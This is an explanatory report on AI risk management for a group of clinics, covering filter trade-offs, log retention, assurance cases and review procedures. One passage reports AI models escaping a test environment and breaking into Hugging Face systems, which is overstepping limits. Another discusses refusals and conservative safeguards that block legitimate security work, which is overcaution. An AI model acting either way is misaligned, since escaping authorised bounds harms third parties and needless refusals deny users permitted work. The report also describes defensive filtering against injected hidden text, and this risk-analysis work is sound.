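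Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that only about 40 organisations had access in April to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. By June, after two months of lobbying, the number had passed 200. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that cost and changing rules largely prevent small and medium-sized firms, which would include the clinics, from using the most advanced models. The experts it consulted said that firms can prepare for AI-driven attacks without those models.

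Vetting can keep out people with bad intentions, but an honest user's model may still exceed its instructions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and code. Identity checks would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI's own staff were running the test. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the incident so that it keeps to the systems a user has authorised.

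### The business interest in fewer refusals

Developers lose customers when their models refuse requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading models, and OpenAI presented its 95 per cent completion rate as an answer to such complaints. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says that selective access lets both companies earn money from models they think are too risky to sell freely, while they consider listing their shares. This gives them a reason to keep widening access, especially since customers notice refusals at once and misuse usually harms someone else.

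Anthropic told Axios that it had deliberately set Fable 5's safeguards conservatively at launch. The model passed risky requests to an older one, Opus 4.8, and the company accepted that this would catch some legitimate security work. After the government's intervention in June, security experts feared that developers would go further and remove capabilities that defenders already relied on.

Defenders who get access can also lose control of their data. In October OpenAI told members of Daybreak Blue that it would use sessions from personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing. Members objected that they might be training a competitor. Johnson reports that OpenAI then said members could still opt out of training, and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse.

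The clinics will face the same pressure when their supplier announces an update with fewer refusals. Suppose the new filter wrongly stops 0.5 per cent of harmless messages but catches 80 per cent of attacks instead of 95. The nurse's extra work would fall from 66 minutes a day to 35, which the finance director would notice. But the number of malicious messages reaching the assistant would rise from about 37 a year to 146, and the clinics would miss this unless they reran their test attacks along with their harmless messages.

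## Deciding conflicts and checking the finished analysis

The people responsible for the clinics' objectives disagree about the supplier's new filter. The finance director likes it because it would save the nurse 31 minutes a day, and the medical director likes it because it would hold back half as many urgent messages. The head of IT security objects because about 110 more malicious messages a year would reach the assistant. All three accept these figures, so more analysis would not settle the dispute.

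NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists seven qualities of a trustworthy AI system, including safety, security, privacy and fairness, and NIST expects them to conflict. For example, when data are sparse, a technique that protects privacy can make a model less accurate, which may affect fairness. NIST says that analysis can reveal a trade-off and its size but can't determine how to resolve it. That decision depends on the values at stake in each setting, and NIST asks that it be transparent and justifiable.

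NIST is firmer about physical harm, saying that risks of death or serious injury should get the most urgent attention and the most thorough process. NIST's framework doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, but Tech Policy Press' *Five Takeaways from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* notes that the framework treats stopping as a possible response to significant risks.

The wording may change, because NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. If the clinics want fair access for people who phone, they should write down their own reasons for it.

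### A procedure for conflicts

The clinics can settle many conflicts without weighing one objective against another. They take these steps in order:

1. Look for a redesign that removes the conflict.
2. Drop any option that is worse than another on at least one objective and better on none.
3. Drop any option that breaches a hard limit.
4. If an option intrudes on someone's privacy or another right, ask whether the intrusion is necessary, meaning that no gentler option would achieve the same purpose, and whether it is in proportion to the benefit.
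5. Weigh the remaining options, then change the weights to see whether the choice holds.

Weighing comes last because people disagree about weights and can adjust them to get the answer they want. If the clinics weighed first, a large enough saving could outweigh a patient's safety. If no option passes the first four steps, the clinics should drop the feature.

A design is easiest to change before anything is built. Johnson and Kelly describe a method in which software architects work out how a design meets each quality goal and where the goals conflict. The method typically takes four days and is most useful at the design stage.

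### Applying the procedure to the message logs

The clinics' three logging options were to keep all text for 24 months (A), keep all text for 30 days and flagged text for 180 days (B), or keep only event records (C).

The clinics can remove part of the conflict by redesigning the filter to note in the event record when a letter contains invisible text. Investigators can then learn this without the letter. But some investigations still need text that only the log holds, such as a draft with an invented medical history that a nurse corrected before sending. The clinics therefore include in option B the hold on messages that a nurse moves from the routine queue to the urgent one, set at 180 days. At two such messages a day, this adds 300 messages to the 63,300 already held.

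The second step eliminates a variant of option A that stores every complete prompt, because it would add copies of each patient's history without giving investigators any more information. Options A, B and C all remain because each is better than the others in some respect.

None of the three violates a hard limit by itself, but letting the assistant search the log for similar past cases would, because the assistant may open only the sender's record and the log contains other patients' words.

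For the fourth step, the clinics need to know what storing the text would achieve. Suppose 50 incidents a year require text found only in the log. Staff notice 40 within 30 days, eight more within 180 days and the last two later. Flags and holds preserve the text for four of those eight.

| Option | Messages held | Incidents a year that staff can examine |
|---|---|---|
| A. All text for 24 months | 1,460,000 | 50 |
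| B. 30 days, or 180 if flagged or on hold | 63,600 | 44 |
| C. Event records only | 0 | 0 |

Option A has some value because no gentler option on the list covers the last six incidents. But to examine them, the clinics would have to hold about 1.4 million more messages, or roughly 233,000 for each extra incident. That is out of proportion, so they drop option A. Option B passes for now, although the compliance manager should check whether keeping messages for 20 days would work almost as well as 30.

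The last step is to weigh B against C. The directors can do this without putting a price on privacy by asking how many stored messages they would accept to examine one more incident a year. Option B beats C if the answer is above about 1,450 (63,600/44), and it beats A if the answer is below 233,000. Two directors could give answers that differ by a factor of 100 and still both choose B.

The choice is more sensitive to the number of incidents. If only five a year needed the text, the lower limit would rise to about 14,500, and a director who would accept 10,000 messages per incident would switch to option C. The clinics should therefore count these incidents during the first few months and decide again. A clinic that treats only addiction might choose option C from the start, because a leak of its messages would do more damage.

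### Four views on weighing

Many engineers hold that safety should always come first, because a death can't be reversed or compensated and a fixed rule protects staff from pressure to save money. Johnson and Kelly observe that safety is often non-negotiable and that people largely agree on what counts as harm, whereas security work is more often about spending in proportion to the threat. They add that giving safety precedence has led engineers to oversimplify security. For example, a safety-first rule seems to favour the clinics' new filter because it delays fewer urgent patients, but the attacks it lets through could fill the calendar and delay those patients too. Taken literally, the rule would also justify opening every record to every employee if this might save one life in a century. NIST's advice on urgency doesn't go that far, because it concerns which risks to deal with first.

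Others hold that some rights may not be traded at all. This protects a person whose serious loss would otherwise be outweighed by small gains to many people. A patient whose family learns of her pregnancy from a careless reply gets no benefit from the seconds the assistant saved everyone else. The view is harder to apply when two people's rights conflict. If a man writes to the clinics that he is going to hurt his wife, absolute confidentiality would stop them from warning her. European law avoids this problem for most rights by allowing limits that are necessary and proportionate and that leave the core of the right intact.

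British safety law requires employers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In 1949, in a case about a miner's death, an English court held that an employer may stop only when the money, time and trouble of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This rule is attractive because it still applies after a system has met its threshold. The assistant's seven mis-sorted urgent messages a year are within the clinics' limit, but if a €2,000 check would prevent half of them, the clinics should buy it. The rule is less suited to measures that reduce patients' privacy, such as keeping a longer log, because an employer can decide how much of its own money to give up but not how much of someone else's privacy.

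Comparing costs with benefits makes the best use of a limited budget. If €50,000 could prevent one injury a year in the message queue or one every ten years in the booking system, spending it on the queue prevents more injuries. The comparison also exposes trade-offs that managers might prefer to leave vague. But it is based only on totals. Testing the assistant properly in the clinics' second language costs about as much as testing it in the first and helps one-nineteenth as many urgent patients, so a cost-benefit analysis could lead managers to leave those patients with a less reliable service.

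The procedure gives each view a limited role. Safety and rights set the hard limits, and the test of necessity and proportion protects rights that the law allows the clinics to restrict. The clinics can then compare the benefits and drawbacks of the remaining options, and they should keep reducing the risk of injury until the next measure would be grossly disproportionate. Someone who believes that privacy may never be traded will still object to option B, and the clinics can't use the procedure to prove that person wrong, but they can use it to identify where they disagree.

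### Who decides, and what they write down

The finance director shouldn't approve the new filter, because he would get the credit for the saving while the extra attacks would threaten an objective that the head of IT security is responsible for. She shouldn't reject it alone either, because the medical director is responsible for the urgent messages that the current filter delays. A specialist in one field may also misjudge the risks in another, as Johnson and Kelly warn.

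Each owner should therefore accept residual risk only for their own objective. If an affected owner refuses, the decision goes to the clinics' directors, who may choose between objectives but may not waive a hard limit. This fits ISACA's advice that executives set the organisation's risk appetite, approve priorities and receive reports on residual risk. ISACA also makes the chief information security officer ultimately responsible for threat modelling. That could work for an analysis of attacks, but at the clinics it would put the owner of two security objectives in charge of everyone else's objectives.

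NIST says that everyone involved in building and running an AI system shares responsibility for deciding whether and how to use it, and that a broad set of interested people should inform the decision. Shared responsibility can leave nobody answerable, so the clinics should name one person to answer for each decision. They should also consult patients, because even the medical director accepts a risk that other people will bear.

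A decision record lets a later reader see whether the reasons still hold. The clinics' record for the logs might look like this:

| Entry | Logging decision |
|---|---|
| Options | A, B with holds, C, and complete prompts for 24 months |
| Choice and reasons | B with holds. A is out of proportion, C leaves 50 incidents a year unexamined, and complete prompts add copies without adding information |
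| Dissent | The medical director wanted all text kept for 180 days, because injuries can come to light slowly |
| Residual risk | Staff can't fully examine about six incidents a year, and may miss an attack spread over many months |
| Accepted by | Medical director (objective 1), head of IT security (2 and 4), head of patient services (3), compliance manager (8) |
| Review date | 1 July 2027, or earlier if EU guidance on the overlap between the AI Act and the GDPR appears |

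If an injury comes to light after 100 days and the draft is gone, the reviewer can tell from the medical director's recorded objection which assumption to examine first. People tend to leave out such objections because they look like a failure to agree.

### An assurance case for urgent messages

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system meets an objective. It divides a main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one, and it states its assumptions. For the first objective, the clinics' main claim is that a clinician reads at least 999 in every 1,000 urgent messages within 30 minutes. The main claim shouldn't be that the assistant "is safe" because, as Khlaaf warns, loose use of established safety and security terms can give people a false sense of safety.

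With 14,600 urgent messages a year, this allows 14.6 late readings. The clinics divide them among the three places where a delay can begin.

| Smaller claim | Late readings allowed a year | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant ranks urgent messages correctly | 7.3 | A test on about 6,000 urgent messages with no failures | The supplier changes the model after the test |
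| A nurse reads messages held by the filter in time | 3.65 | Event records showing that she reads 39 in 40 within 30 minutes | Nobody covers her breaks |
| Clinicians read the urgent queue in time | 3.65 | Event records for every message in that queue | False alarms make the queue too long |

The case assumes that a nurse is on duty whenever patients can write in, and that delays begin nowhere else.

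Dividing the allowance exposes two faults in the clinics' plans. The clinics had expected the nurse to read only 19 in 20 held messages in time. At that rate, a single delay in the urgent queue would make the main claim false, so she has to read 39 in 40 in time. The new filter would create the same margin by holding half as many urgent messages, but it would let more attacks through.

The planned accuracy test is also too small. Its 3,000 messages are enough to check the threshold for the whole objective, but the assistant may use only half of that allowance, or one in 2,000. Confirming that rate takes about 6,000 messages. The second language is a harder problem because it brings in only 730 urgent messages a year, so one late reading would exceed that group's annual allowance of 0.73.

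Records of what people do are stronger evidence than statements of what they intend to do. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They disagreed mostly when a document described a protection but nothing they could inspect showed that it was in force. In ambiguous cases, the lower score prevailed. At the clinics, a written rule that the nurse must read held messages within 30 minutes would deserve a low score until event records showed that she was meeting that limit.

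Some objectives need a less detailed case. Johnson and Kelly recommend matching the time, expertise and evidence to the size of the risk. For the objective that staff rewrite fewer than one draft in ten, a monthly count is enough.

### Tests for a reviewer

A reviewer who took no part in the analysis should start with the register and trace every objective to at least one threat, or to a written reason why there is none. At the clinics, the reviewer would find that none of the five chains of events affects the third, sixth or eighth objective. The third needs a chain in which a reply reveals a pregnancy that the assistant inferred, and the sixth needs one for an outage, which the clinics rated but never traced to its causes. For the eighth, which concerns legal paperwork, it might be enough to write that the compliance manager tracks its deadlines separately.

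The reviewer then checks that someone has compared every measure with all eight objectives. Late additions are the most likely to have been missed. For instance, the hold on messages that nurses move to the urgent queue was added to the plan during the logging decision, after the clinics had filled in their grid. Because of this hold, the log keeps messages from some of the sickest patients six times as long as ordinary messages. That may be justified, but the head of IT security should know about it before she accepts the risk.

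A second team should also repeat the ratings without seeing the first team's scores. The review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists a common failure in which the same experts supply a model's numbers and validate the model. Its checklist includes varying the inputs that analysts know least about.

Ratings can be fairly consistent when the instructions are detailed. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) analyses a protocol that lets AI agents make purchases. Eight outside experts each assessed 15 of its threats by answering 21 questions per threat, and the researchers calculated severity from the answers. The result matched the original rating in 111 of 120 cases. Agreement adjusted for chance was also high, at 0.80 out of 1, but the uncertainty range was wide, from 0.52 to 0.98. The two assessors who scored security controls agreed exactly on only 18 of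 30, although 11 of the other 12 scores were one level apart. A one-level difference can still matter if it decides whether a threat gets any of the budget.

Two teams can make the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't show that their ratings are correct. A language model isn't a good replacement for the second team either. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five models with human assessors and found that the models followed the same general pattern as the humans but consistently rated cybersecurity risks lower. The human assessors may have been too cautious, but a clinic that used a model to check its ratings could still wrongly conclude that it had overestimated its risks.

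Analysts agree much less about which threats exist. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, gave two teams of experts from the vehicle industry six hours to analyse the same design, a phone app that updates a vehicle's software. One team used STRIDE, and the other used a variant that starts from the most valuable assets and follows them through the system. They found 12 and 13 correct threats, but only six in common. The STRIDE team found four high-priority threats, and the other team found the same four and four more. In one place where the STRIDE team missed a threat, it had written "Repudiation is not a problem" in its notes.

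The formula for estimating missed threats gives a total of 12 × 13 / 6 = 26. The teams found 19 between them, so they missed about seven. For high-priority threats alone, the estimate is 4 × 8 / 4 = 8, which means the teams together found them all. These figures are rough, partly because the second team deliberately skipped less important parts of the design. With only two teams, nobody can tell whether their results differed because of the method or the people.

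Automated searches also miss threats. *Beyond the Mandate* compared its catalogue of 48 threats with the output of STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis. The program produced 124 threat descriptions, which covered 32 of the 48 threats, 13 of them only partly. Two outside specialists concluded that the 16 threats it missed were all genuine. The program did worst on gaps in accountability, such as missing evidence of who approved a payment, where it missed four of seven threats. It ran only once on each of five system designs, so repeated runs might have found more.

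Repeating the ratings is therefore less valuable than having a second team search for threats again. If the clinics can afford only one day of outside help, they should use most of it for a fresh search that starts from the urgent queue and the patient records, and rescore only the threats near a boundary. Even two good searches may not find every threat. The review of research methods reports only moderate confidence in threat modelling, partly because few researchers have checked their models against real incidents.

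### What reopens the analysis

ISACA recommends a review every quarter and after events such as a model update, a new data source or a new supplier. The clinics don't have to repeat everything each time.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model or its filter | Tests of ranking in each language, attacks and harmless messages |
| The assistant gains a tool, such as sending replies itself | The control diagram, with all seven owners, and everything that follows from it |
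| The clinics use new data or fine-tune the model | The privacy analysis and the grid of measures |
| The clinics add a language or start treating children | The operating conditions and the tests for that group |
| A law, deadline or official guideline changes | The legal duties, and any decision that relied on the old rule |
| A complaint or near miss matches no chain | The search for threats in that part of the system |
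| Event records show that an objective has missed its threshold | Its assurance case and the acceptance of residual risk |

Every item in the table depends on someone noticing the event, and a supplier can change a rented model without telling its customers. The clinics should ask for a contract term requiring notice of changes, and should also run the same 300 invented urgent messages through the assistant every week. If an update made it mis-sort one urgent message in 100, the clinics would have a 95 per cent chance of catching the problem in the first week. If the rate rose only to one in 1,000, twice what the assurance case allows, the chance would be about 26 per cent.
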